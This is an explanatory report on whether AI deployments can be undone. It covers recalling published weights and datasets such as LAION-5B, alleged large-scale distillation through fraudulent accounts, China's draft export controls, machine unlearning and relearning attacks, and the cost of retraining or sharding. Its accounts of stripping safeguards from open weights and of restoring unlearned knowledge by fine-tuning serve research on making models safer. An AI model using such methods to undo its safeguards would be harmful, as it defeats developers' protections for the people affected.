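Anyone who holds published weights can also remove the safeguards the developer built in. A model that resisted such changes would make publication less risky, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists building modification-resistant models as an unsolved problem. It also warns that many of the tools it discusses are "hypothetical and speculative".

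### Repairing copies instead of recalling them

The most careful attempt at a recall involved LAION-5B, a dataset that developers used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 and many other image generators. It lists the web addresses of about 5.8 billion images, with a caption for each. In December 2023 researchers found that it linked to hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

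LAION (2024), the non-profit that had published the list, withdrew it on 19 December. It took down every accessible copy it knew of and urged anyone else with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. Eight months later it released a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion entries. It had removed 2,236 links that matched lists of abuse images held by child protection organisations and the Stanford researchers.

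People who still had the old version could compare their copy with the new version's index and delete any entries missing from the index, without downloading the new version in full. LAION had also removed tens of millions of other entries, so the comparison does not reveal which few lead to illegal images. This method repairs a copy without LAION having to know who has it, but it needs the owner's cooperation, and in the same announcement LAION was still urging laboratories to stop using the old version.

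LAION-5B was also easier to recall than a file of weights because it contains the addresses of pictures, not the pictures themselves. Whoever hosts a picture can take it down, which disables that entry in every copy of the list, including copies that LAION will never find. LAION estimates that some 1,228 of the 2,236 links were already dead. Downloaded model weights can't be disabled this way because they work without an outside connection.

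Researchers who want the cleaned version must now state their affiliation, so LAION would know whom to contact if it found another problem. But registration does not always prevent leaks. Meta also knew which researchers it had approved to use LLaMA, and the model leaked anyway.

None of this changed the models that developers had already trained on the old list. The Stanford researchers had recommended that developers retire such models and stop distributing them "where feasible", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). After the cleaned dataset appeared, David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised LAION's improvements and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", ABC News reported.

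### Models that learned from other models

Unlike a fine-tuned model, which starts from its parent's weights, a distilled model does not contain those weights, and its developer may never have had them.

To distil a model (the teacher), a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers, and trains a second model (usually called the student) to produce similar ones. The student then runs without the teacher. If the provider deletes the teacher, the developer still has the saved answers and the student's weights. Deletion only prevents the developer from collecting more answers, so a provider who wants to stop distillation has to notice it while the questions are still arriving.

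On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies estimated that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in millions of interactions since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. Z.AI also helped write Tse and colleagues' framework for open-weight models.

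*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports allegations that Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT to build its Kimi models, and that Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its Qwen models. The US agencies consider this practice, known as distillation, "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies work. They add that the $5.6 million DeepSeek spent on training excludes the cost of the data it acquired this way.

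China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. Its spokesperson said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

Distillation is hard to catch in time. In February, Anthropic disclosed that three of the companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

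The accusation matters here because Claude and GPT are hosted models, while several of the models that allegedly learned from them are open-weight. If Anthropic deleted Claude tomorrow, a copy of Kimi on somebody's computer would work just as it does now. That holds whether or not the agencies are right about how Moonshot built Kimi. If they have exaggerated, Kimi learned less from Claude than they allege, and deleting Claude would be an even worse way to remove Kimi's abilities.

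Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said that there is "nothing open about supposedly open models" that come from malicious exploitation (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*). He may be right that "open" is the wrong word for them. A court that agreed with him could perhaps punish the company behind such a model or forbid American firms to use its models, but the model files would still run.

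Distillation therefore weakens the idea that hosting a model keeps its deployment reversible. The provider can withdraw its own model but not the models others have already trained on its answers, and a popular service gives out a great many answers every day.

### Text already on the web

A model's outputs are even more scattered than its copies. A website owner can delete an AI-written article, and a search engine can stop showing it, but each has to decide which articles to remove. No register lists the pages that models wrote. Estimates of AI's share of new web text therefore depend on detection software, which wrongly flags some human writing and misses some AI writing. A watermark would help identify text from models that use one, but not text already posted without one.

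A new model may also learn from a chatbot's old answers even if its developer never sent that chatbot a question, because developers collect much of their training data from the web. The influence of a few generated articles is surely tiny. Through all such text together, though, many later models learn something from a deleted one, and nobody could list them.

### What China's draft export controls leave alone

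On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and its science ministry proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft does not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so it would not apply to models that Chinese companies have already released as open source.

The exemption makes a real difference to which models the controls reach. The draft would restrict a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of several conditions, explains 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from a Chinese magazine. Examples are training that took at least 10²⁶ calculations, a size of at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or a place among the world's ten most capable models. This is how the article applies the draft to four Chinese models:

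| Model | Condition it meets | Published? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | More than 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Largely unaffected |
| Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion parameters | Yes, in an open version | Open version largely unaffected |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Among the top ten, with 1.6 trillion parameters | Yes, under a permissive licence | Largely unaffected |
| ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion parameters | No | No exemption |

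ERNIE 5.0 and Kimi K3 are both above the size limit, so what separates them is that one is already on other people's computers.

The ministry's spokesperson explained the exemption as a way to encourage open source and international cooperation, and the ministry did not say that it was giving up on a recall. Those are plausible motives for a country whose open-weight models are popular abroad. But a government that wanted to restrict DeepSeek-V4-Pro would face the same difficulty as Meta did with LLaMA, and the model's licence also allows everyone to copy it.

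The draft treats published technology as beyond control and regulates what is not yet published. Penn drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover installing restricted models on computers abroad, but not using them through websites or apps. The article adds that Chinese authorities had discussed in July limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

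However, the export draft would give a company an automatic licence to publish a new model almost as soon as it reported its plans. Publication could then become an easy way to move a model permanently beyond the controls. The ministry could make the licence harder to obtain, but only for models that companies had not yet released. The draft hardly addresses the separate problem of reviewing models before release.

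### Whether old copies still matter

One argument against worrying about copies that nobody can recall is that they soon become outdated. Comfy-Org describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as several major generations out of date and says it keeps the file for purposes such as testing old models. The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to the Singapore Consensus, so someone who wants a capable model will usually download a recent one. Building an equivalent model is also getting cheaper. On this view, the copies that spread in 2023 are mostly of historical interest.

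Stable Diffusion 1.5 was already about two years old when Hugging Face counted 6 million downloads of it in a month. Stanford's researchers had called it the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. ABC News described it as an older, lightly filtered version, and the light filtering was probably part of its appeal. Better models with stronger safeguards had come out since, but they had not replaced it.

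How much a model's age matters depends on whether newer models help people defend against its misuse. A criminal who searches for software flaws with an old model is competing with defenders who have newer ones and may already have found and repaired the same flaws. His copy becomes less dangerous every year, at least against organisations that install their updates. But if someone uses an old image generator to make fake nude pictures of a woman he works with, the pictures humiliate her just as much when other people have access to a better one.

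Biological weapons are somewhere in between. If a published model could give an attacker the help he needed, it could still do so in ten years, even if newer models were far more capable overall. Better screening of DNA orders might, however, make the old copy less useful to him.

How much a recall helps also depends on what other models are available. If a dozen similar models can be downloaded, removing one does little to reduce misuse, even if the recall reaches every copy. If a model can do something harmful that no other downloadable model can, removing it could help a great deal, but the developer would have to act before people had copied it widely and before a competitor had caught up. Open models lag closed ones by several months, which leaves little time, and Runway removed its page after about two years.

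## Whether a trained model can be made to forget data

Even if nobody can recall every copy of a model, its developer might be able to repair the copy it holds. For example, a company that trained its chatbot on a pirated novel would want to remove the novel from the model's weights and keep everything else the model learned.

Deleting the novel from the training collection does not change the model's weights, which hold no separate record of the novel that the company could delete. Removing data from a model therefore usually means training a new model without it, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains. Retraining a large model is so expensive that researchers have looked for cheaper ways to get nearly the same result, called approximate unlearning.

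### What would count as forgetting

Suppose a developer trained model M on a dataset D and now wants to remove part of it, the forget set F. The rest of D is the retain set. An unlearning procedure U takes M and F and returns new weights, and it succeeds if

U(M, F) ≈ the model that training on D without F would have produced.

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give different weights. The definition of unlearning therefore compares probabilities. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), exact unlearning must produce every possible set of weights with the same probability as retraining without the deleted data, and matching the retrained model on a finite list of prompts is not enough. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. In one common version, the probability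 of any outcome under either unlearning or retraining may be at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, neither probability can be more than about 10% larger than the other.

A model that meets this standard may still answer some questions about the novel correctly. If the retain set includes reviews, a retrained model could name the hero, and so should the unlearned one. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model that refuses every question about the book may be further from the target than one that gets some answers right. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for attempts to match a retrained model, but many papers use it for other aims, such as making a model refuse dangerous requests.

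Yoon and colleagues also describe a model that learned from worked maths solutions its developer had no right to use. After unlearning, the model no longer reproduces those solutions but still solves similar hard problems. If a model retrained without the solutions could not solve these problems, the disputed data still influences the original model's weights, and testing only for copied solutions would not reveal this.

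### How the usual methods work

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. Gradient ascent does the reverse for the forget set, adjusting the weights so that the model predicts those texts worse. Predictions can always get worse, so the process has no natural end, and a model that undergoes too much of it may produce nonsense on every subject. Developers usually add a second term to prevent this:

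total loss = forget term + λ × retain term

The procedure minimizes this total. The forget term is the negative of the loss on the forget set, so it falls as the model's predictions on that set get worse. The retain term is either the ordinary loss on retained texts or a measure of how far the model's predictions on them have moved from the original model's. The developer chooses λ. The model loses other abilities if λ is too low and hardly forgets anything if it is too high.

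Negative preference optimization also makes the forgotten text less likely, but it pushes less hard as it succeeds. Let r be the text's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. Each step pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, multiplied by

2r^β / (1 + r^β),

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. At the start r is 1, so the factor is 1 and the two methods agree. With β = 1, by the time the text is a hundredth as likely as before, the factor has dropped to about 0.02 and the model has almost stopped changing.

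The random-label method is meant to imitate a model that never saw the data, by replacing the correct answers in the forget set with random ones and training the model on those. It does this rather poorly, since a model that had never seen a particular novel would still continue a sentence from it in sensible English.

Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and negative preference optimization as suppression because both change how likely certain outputs are without guaranteeing that the model matches one retrained without the data.

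### Removing data and controlling outputs

Even perfect removal of data may not change a model's outputs in the way someone wants. Suppose a film studio asks a developer to stop its image generator from drawing Spiderman. The developer deletes every copyrighted picture of him that it can find and trains a new model. Bogen and colleagues explain that the new model might still draw him, because the remaining pictures could include people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. To be safe, the developer would have to delete everything related to comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form, which would leave the generator of little use.

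This has already happened with Mickey Mouse. The developers of the image generator CommonCanvas trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of the character. But the data included people's own photographs, for example from Disney World, and the model can still draw a recognisable Mickey.

Blocking a system's output does not necessarily remove the underlying information. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise him, so its developer has probably trained it on pictures of him. The whole system would then still contain information about Spiderman, even if the generator did not. Users can also supply information that a model has lost. If someone pastes a forgotten document into a chat, the model can usually discuss it as well as it could before.

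Even deciding which dangerous knowledge belongs in the forget set is hard. A developer can delete a paper on designing viruses, but Bogen and colleagues observe that an ordinary high school chemistry course contains enough to work out the formulas of toxic molecules. Removing school chemistry too would produce a chatbot that few people would want.

The right remedy for the novelist therefore depends on the complaint. If the novelist objects that the company used the book without permission, only removal resolves the complaint, regardless of what the chatbot writes afterwards. If the problem is that readers are getting whole chapters free, suppression may be enough, while removal alone might fail because fans may have quoted long passages on websites that remain in the training data.

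### What comes back after a little more training

The usual methods make a model worse at reproducing the forget set, but the information may still be in the weights. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested this mainly on Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-7B, models with about 6 and 7 billion weights. They compared six main methods: gradient ascent alone, gradient ascent with each of the two retain terms, negative preference optimization with and without a retain term, and random labels. Yi-6B had to forget scientific abstracts and program code, and Qwen2.5-7B had to forget maths problems. After unlearning, they fine-tuned each model briefly, which they call relearning, and measured its accuracy again.

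With a single request to forget, Yi-6B started at 78.9 per cent accuracy on the forget set. The random-label method lowered this to between 74 and 78 per cent, and gradient ascent with the retain term that compares predictions with the original model's lowered it to between 66 and 71 per cent. After relearning, accuracy returned to about 77 per cent with both methods. This recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because neither method had lowered accuracy much. The main results also include no retrained model to show how far accuracy should have fallen.

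The results for a long series of requests are much clearer. Xu and colleagues sort the outcomes into four regimes. They call forgetting catastrophic if accuracy on the retain set collapses too, and irreversible if relearning fails to restore accuracy on the forget set. These examples from Yi-6B give accuracy in per cent before unlearning, after it, and after relearning:

| Regime | Example | Forget set | Retain set |
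|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, not catastrophic | One request, random labels | 78.9 → 74–78 → about 77 | Falls by at most 3.4 points |
| Reversible, catastrophic | 100 requests, gradient ascent in small steps | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | 100 requests, steps six times as large | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 |
| Irreversible, not catastrophic | 50 requests, gradient ascent focused on selected weights | 78.9 → 27.8 → 31.5 | 65.5 → 51.4 → 53.5 |

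In the second row, a model that seemed to have lost nearly everything recovered completely. Its accuracy on the retain set went from 6.2 back to 65.0 per cent even though the relearning data did not include those texts, so that ability must have survived in the weights. The recovery on the forget set is weaker evidence, because relearning used that set and the model may simply have learned the answers again. In the main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance, and retained or unrelated texts also helped, though more slowly.

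Xu and colleagues' measurements of how far each layer's activity had moved from its original pattern support this. After relearning, the average distance fell from 11.5 to 1.4 for the model in the second row and from 133 to 105 for the one in the third. A small change near the last layer can ruin a model's answers while the earlier layers work much as before, so poor accuracy alone is bad evidence of erasure.

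A common privacy test was also misleading. It uses the probabilities a model gives to a text to guess whether the text was in the training data, and a score of 50 is no better than chance. For the ruined model in the third row, the score fell from 70.8 to 26.1, then rose to 74.5 after relearning, although the model could still answer almost nothing. An auditor relying on this test might conclude that the model remembered the data better than it had at first.

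The fourth row shows the result developers want, but Xu and colleagues call it only "seemingly irreversible". In that test they retrained the model on unrelated data. In another they used half of the retain set, and accuracy on the forget set rose from 37.8 to 46.9 per cent. Neither test used any of the forgotten texts. Forgetting also made the model much worse on the retain set, where it lost 12 to 14 points in the example shown. The same pattern appeared in two other models, each with about 8 billion weights. All the models in the study are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

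Testing without the forgotten texts is realistic in some cases. Someone who needs a chatbot to read a pirated novel has no copy to use for relearning. But a test of whether the novel's influence has left the weights omits important evidence if it avoids the novel's text.

### Why the order of training matters

Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization can work from the data to be forgotten alone, so they need little compute. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) calls such methods local and shows that they cannot always match retraining without that data. Developers train models in stages, for instance on general text, then on following instructions, then on refusing dangerous requests. Two models that go through the same stages in a different order end up with different weights, and local unlearning can widen the difference.

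The simplest case is a model with one weight, w, which is also its prediction for a forgotten example whose correct answer is y. The loss is (w − y)². A step of gradient ascent adds 2η(w − y) to the weight, where η is the size of the step. If two models take the same step and one subtracts the second weight from the first, y cancels out:

new gap = (1 + 2η) × old gap

With η = 0.025, the gap grows by 5 per cent a step and is about 130 times as wide after 100 steps.

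Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear models with more weights than they need to fit the data. After enough unlearning steps, the gap between the two models' predictions grows exponentially, so they cannot both stay close to the same retrained model. Retraining may also depend on the order of the stages, which would give each model a different retrained model to match. Even then, at least one must eventually end up far from its match, because the retrained models stay fixed while the unlearned models move apart.

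Developers usually stop long before that to avoid ruining the model, so the theorem alone does not show that the problem matters in practice. Yu and colleagues therefore tested five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets in turn, covering instructions, facts about invented authors, maths and refusals, and varied only where the refusals came in the sequence. They then used the same procedure to make each model unlearn the refusals. Models trained in different orders diverged within a few steps. In some, the order changed the effect on maths accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Forgetting was usually slowest when the refusals had come last.

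In a smaller experiment, the researchers made a model unlearn one wording of a response and checked a second wording with the same meaning. In four of the six training orders, only the first wording became less likely. A developer who tested only that wording would think the method had worked every time.

The theorem does not cover methods that use retained data, that prepare for unlearning during training, or that come with proofs based on stronger assumptions. It therefore does not cover gradient ascent with a retain term, though that method may still not match retraining. The company in the example could use such methods because it has its training data and knows the order of its training stages. The school's supplier probably has neither, since most open-weight releases leave out the training data. It would then have to use the local methods that the theorem covers.

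### Better methods

Records of a model's history can help. Developers routinely save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, in case something goes wrong. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, take a checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set and fine-tune it on that set. The change in its weights is an estimate of what the data does to a model, and they subtract a multiple of this change from the final model:

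new weights = final weights − α × (checkpoint after fine-tuning − checkpoint before)

The result was often closer to a retrained model than those of other methods, even when the model had been trained on hundreds of billions of words or word fragments between the checkpoint and the forget set. The method requires that the developer kept a suitable checkpoint and knows when the disputed data entered training. If copies of the novel were scattered through the training data from the start, there may be no useful checkpoint.

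In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) try to do less damage to the model's other abilities. They estimate how strongly each change in the weights would affect predictions on retained text, then choose the change that most suppresses the forget set for a given amount of disturbance to those predictions. In a test with invented authors, a single step produced a model that resembled a retrained one more closely than earlier methods did and kept more of its other abilities. Further fine-tuning weakens the effect, but the developer can often restore it by applying the same change again. They give no formal guarantee, and they exclude cases like the novelist's, in which people withdraw permission to use their data.

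One of the strongest results against relearning comes from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They unlearn a whole set of facts, relearn 80 per cent of them, and test the model on the other 20 per cent, which share as little information as possible with the rest. If accuracy rises, the model can't simply have studied the answers again. The table shows the results for multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, with four options each, so that guessing gives 25 per cent. It starts from an existing method that disrupts a model's internal response to the forget set, and adds two techniques to it:

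| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | After relearning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| Existing method | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| With the new technique | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| With an earlier protective technique | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| With both | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

With both techniques, relearning restored less than 6 points of accuracy, and the model lost little general knowledge. But the new technique does little on its own, and most of the protection comes from the earlier one.

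Xiao and colleagues explain why ordinary unlearning is easy to reverse. A model's internal activity varies a lot along a few directions and only a little along many others. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the high-variance directions, which relearning also restores fastest. In a simplified model, the share of the change that relearning reverses along a direction is about 1 − exp(−c × variance × steps), where c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time relearning has reversed 99 per cent of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 4.5 per cent along the second. The new technique therefore concentrates unlearning on the low-variance directions.

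Other recent methods have weaknesses that a good score can hide. *BLADE* (2026) reports a score of 0.97 out of 1, judged by another AI model, in one test with invented authors, but adds that the method is weakened by relearning. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resists relearning better than gradient ascent and negative preference optimization but falls short of retraining. *H2DF* (2026) describes its method as a way to control how much a model forgets, not as certified deletion, and notes that results vary substantially with the random numbers used in a run.

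### What the benchmarks measure

Three benchmarks dominate the field, according to *K-Bench* (2026). One of them, TOFU, contains 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026). Because the authors don't exist, researchers can be confident that the model learned about them nowhere else, and they can cheaply train a comparison model that never saw the forgotten ones. These conditions make TOFU a fair scientific test but a poor imitation of the novelist's problem. The company's model may have been trained on hundreds of other documents that describe the novel's plot, and producing a comparison model would cost as much as retraining the model to remove the novel.

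MUSE uses news articles and books and measures six properties, including copied text, factual recall and privacy leaks. It provides a retrained model but uses it mainly for the privacy test. For copied text and factual recall, a lower score counts as better, so a model that refuses to answer can do well. Yoon and colleagues add that some later studies have the same problem because they use TOFU without its retrained model.

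The third benchmark, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and is the source of the cybersecurity questions in the table. It doesn't specify exactly which original training data should be forgotten, so there is no model retrained without that data to compare against. It measures whether a dangerous ability has declined, which is useful for safety but is weak evidence of whether a particular document still influences the weights.

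*K-Bench* criticises all three for checking only one kind of output from a model and declaring success once the information stops appearing there. A chatbot may answer a direct question with "I don't know" but still use the same fact in a story or a piece of code.

Similar scores can also come from very different changes to the weights. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) applied 12 methods to four models and measured how much each method changed the weights' sensitivity to three kinds of text: the dangerous text to be forgotten, harmless text from the same field, and general text. In a model with 8 billion weights, three methods barely changed sensitivity to the dangerous text. RMU, a well-known method, changed sensitivity by 7.1 per cent on the dangerous text, 6.0 per cent on harmless text from the same fields, and only 0.2 per cent on general text. A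 benchmark that checks only general knowledge would miss most of the damage to ordinary biology and computing. These measurements show where a model changed, but they cannot prove that it lost the information.

Tests of the weights also don't check the rest of the system. Xu, Du and their colleagues note in their survey that a deployed chatbot may keep the same information in a search index, a cache or its memory of earlier conversations. If the company makes its model unlearn the novel but leaves a copy in the search index, the chatbot can still give users the pages. Old copies of the weights are also a risk. *TRACE* (2026) reports that someone who has a model from both before and after approximate unlearning can recover some of the removed text.

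### What a developer can promise

A company that hosts its model can use unlearning and a filter to make pages of the novel appear much less often. Users can't fine-tune the model unless the company offers that as a service, in which case it can check the altered model and unlearn again. An outside auditor can estimate the remaining risk by trying thousands of prompts and counting how many still produce a page. Bogen and colleagues think judges and regulators may reasonably accept such best efforts in some cases, rather than demand perfect results.

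The company can promise less for an open-weight model. Even people who install a version that has unlearned the novel may accidentally restore that knowledge by fine-tuning it. The results of Xiao and colleagues suggest that developers can make this harder, but so far only for small models and particular kinds of knowledge.

No company can yet certify that approximate unlearning has erased a book from a large language model. Tests can reveal a failure, for instance when the text returns after fine-tuning on something unrelated, but a test that recovers nothing does not rule out that another would. Mathematical guarantees exist mostly for simpler models and rest on assumptions that large language models do not meet. The most direct check would be to compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the book, but a company that had the retrained model could use it instead. A novelist who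 wants the book's influence gone, or a person who invokes a legal right to erasure and will not accept suppression, therefore has reason to ask for retraining.

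## Whether a model can be rebuilt without the disputed data

Retraining from scratch is the surest way to remove a book's influence. Whether it is practical depends on what the new run costs and how much worse the new model is.

### What a new run costs

Most of the computing bill is for arithmetic. For each token of training text (a word or part of a word), the software performs about six operations per weight: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weight. This gives a simple estimate:

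operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² operations. If a specialised chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes about 29,000 chip-hours, or twelve days on a hundred chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $58,000.

A leading model costs far more to train. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the research nonprofit Epoch AI estimates the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, the highest figure in its database and about 22,000 times the smaller run. At the same speed and price, it would take about 650 million chip-hours and cost $1.3 billion. This is a rough figure, because OpenAI may pay a different price and newer chips do more work in an hour. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure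 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, it spends $1.3 billion in about twelve days. A leading company could therefore afford to retrain a model once, but not in response to every complaint.

The $58,000 for the smaller model covers only one successful training run. The developer also has to pay staff, collect and clean the data, and run experiments beforehand, some of which fail. After the run, it has to complete the later stages of training and test the model for safety.

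Retraining a model also creates work for its customers. Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2023), in *AI Model Disgorgement*, note that even two models trained on the same data can behave differently enough to disrupt software built around one of them. The school's supplier would have to retest its product and perhaps rewrite parts of it. Achille and his co-authors, who worked at Amazon's cloud business, conclude that retraining a very large model after each request is not viable.

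A developer can handle many removal requests in a single retraining run. Nobody would spend $1.3 billion to remove one novel if the novelist would accept a few thousand dollars, but if a dispute covered 500,000 books, the same run would cost about $2,600 a book.

The developer may not need an extra training run. Providers replace their models often, as OpenAI did when it retired GPT-5.1 within weeks of recommending it. If the company leaves the novel out of the next model it was going to train anyway, the additional computing cost is close to zero, so most of the $1.3 billion would pay for removing the book now instead of at the next release. The novelist has to wait for that model, but the company can filter the old one in the meantime.

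### Keeping the data out of the new run

Retraining a model removes only the data that the developer manages to leave out, and copies are easy to miss. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site that was blocking AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) in January 2025. The share of documents containing a passage of 50 consecutive words or word pieces that also appeared on the New York Times website, one of the removed sites, fell only from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent. Many of the remaining passages were in articles that other sites had republished.

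A well-known novel would be in the same position. The company could search for long passages from it and delete the pages where they appear, but this would miss translations and detailed summaries. The novelist and the company would have to agree on whether those belong in the forget set.

The novel's influence can also return through the old model. If the company saves money by starting from the old weights, the new model inherits whatever they encode. If it trains the new model on the old one's answers, some of the novel's influence may pass on by distillation. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) leaves out text generated by models trained on unlicensed data, because the law has not settled whether anyone can license such text freely.

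Achille and his co-authors are more open to using a model's outputs. They suggest training a generator on the original pictures, using it to produce new pictures that differ from them as much as possible, and training a second model only on the new ones. In their test, a model trained this way to classify flowers was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for one trained on the originals. Image generators have improved greatly since 2023, so the gap may be smaller now. The second model's abilities still come from the original pictures, however, so this method does not count as removal.

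### Dividing the data in advance

A developer that expects deletion requests can prepare for them. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a method called SISA, which divides the training data into parts called shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between models during training. The system then combines the models' answers by majority vote or averaging. Each document belongs to only one shard, so if there are 20 shards, deleting a document means retraining one model, or 5 per cent of the whole.

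The method also divides each shard into slices. The developer trains the shard's model on the first slice and saves the weights, then trains it on the first two slices together and saves the weights again, and so on. To delete a document in slice 30, the developer goes back to the weights saved after slice 29 and continues training without the document. With 50 slices, deleting a document from the last one takes about a twenty-fifth of the work of retraining on the whole shard. The developer has to store every set of saved weights, but the unlearning is exact because the document never influenced the weights that remain.

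The savings shrink quickly when requests are scattered. If k requests fall at random on S shards of equal size, the expected share of shards they touch is

1 − (1 − 1/S)^k

If the training data is split into 20 shards, 50 random deletion requests would affect about 92 per cent of the shards on average. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many requests as shards.

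The tests used 20 shards of 50 slices each. Retraining after 8 deletions from a set of shopping records was 4.63 times as fast as starting again, and after 18 deletions from a set of photographed house numbers it was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of picture, retraining after 39 deletions was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points because each model was trained on too few examples of each category. Starting every model from one already trained on other pictures reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points. This would not help the novelist if the starting model's own training data contained the novel.

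All of these models sort things into categories, which is a simpler task than writing. A chatbot made of 20 full-sized models would cost about 20 times as much to run, because all 20 would have to run to produce each word. Smaller models would be cheaper but less capable.

If the developer can guess which data will be disputed, it can put all of that data in one shard. A company that had kept everything from a pirate library in one shard could remove the library by switching off the model trained on that shard, which Achille and colleagues say takes essentially no effort. But they warn that a model trained on a single kind of text becomes biased towards it, and that combining several such models probably gives much worse results than training one model on everything. This would be less of a problem for a library with books on every subject than for a collection of court judgments.

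*IDSISA* (2026) tries to recover some of the lost quality by letting the models for different shards learn from each other. Deleting a document from one shard may then affect every model that learned from that shard's model, so the method retrains all of them in turn. This restores the guarantee but saves less computation.

Other designs keep a base model fixed and attach small parts that the developer can remove. In one of the image classifiers that Achille and his co-authors describe, the base model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the system stores the average list for each category. To forget a picture, the developer removes its numbers from the average, without retraining. For language models, similar designs confine each group of private documents to its own add-on. The school's supplier could use such a design to drop one publisher's schoolbooks in minutes, but not to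 drop the pirated novel, which is in the base model it downloaded.

### Replaying a recorded run

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a method that keeps a single model and a log of its training. For each small batch of examples, the log contains their order, the random seed (a number that fixes the run's chance choices) and the size of the adjustment to the weights. To delete examples, the developer loads the last checkpoint saved before any of them was used, then repeats the rest of the run with blank text in their places.

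Abdullah X deleted a random 5 per cent of the training examples for a model with 2.8 billion weights, then replayed the training run from a data store that no longer contained them. Every weight exactly matched that of a separate reference run. The log used for the replay took up about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one saved copy of the model and its training state. But the replay took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original run, which took 3,183.

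This happened because the developer has to go back to the earliest deleted example. If m examples are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the expected share of the run to repeat is about m/(m + 1). The table compares this with sharding:

| Documents deleted at random | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of a recorded run to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 83% |
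| 20 | 64% | 95% |
| 50 | 92% | 98% |

The middle column does not account for slices, and the last column assumes that the developer saved the weights just before training on the earliest deleted document. Neither method helps much when a company receives thousands of unrelated deletion requests. Replay works much better when all the documents were used late in training, so a developer with doubts about some of its data could train on that data last.

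Abdullah X tested this only on short, single-chip runs that continued training existing models. Leading developers use many thousands of chips at once, and small differences in the order of calculations can change the weights. Replay also requires a log and suitable saved weights from the original run, so developers cannot use it on models they trained without them.

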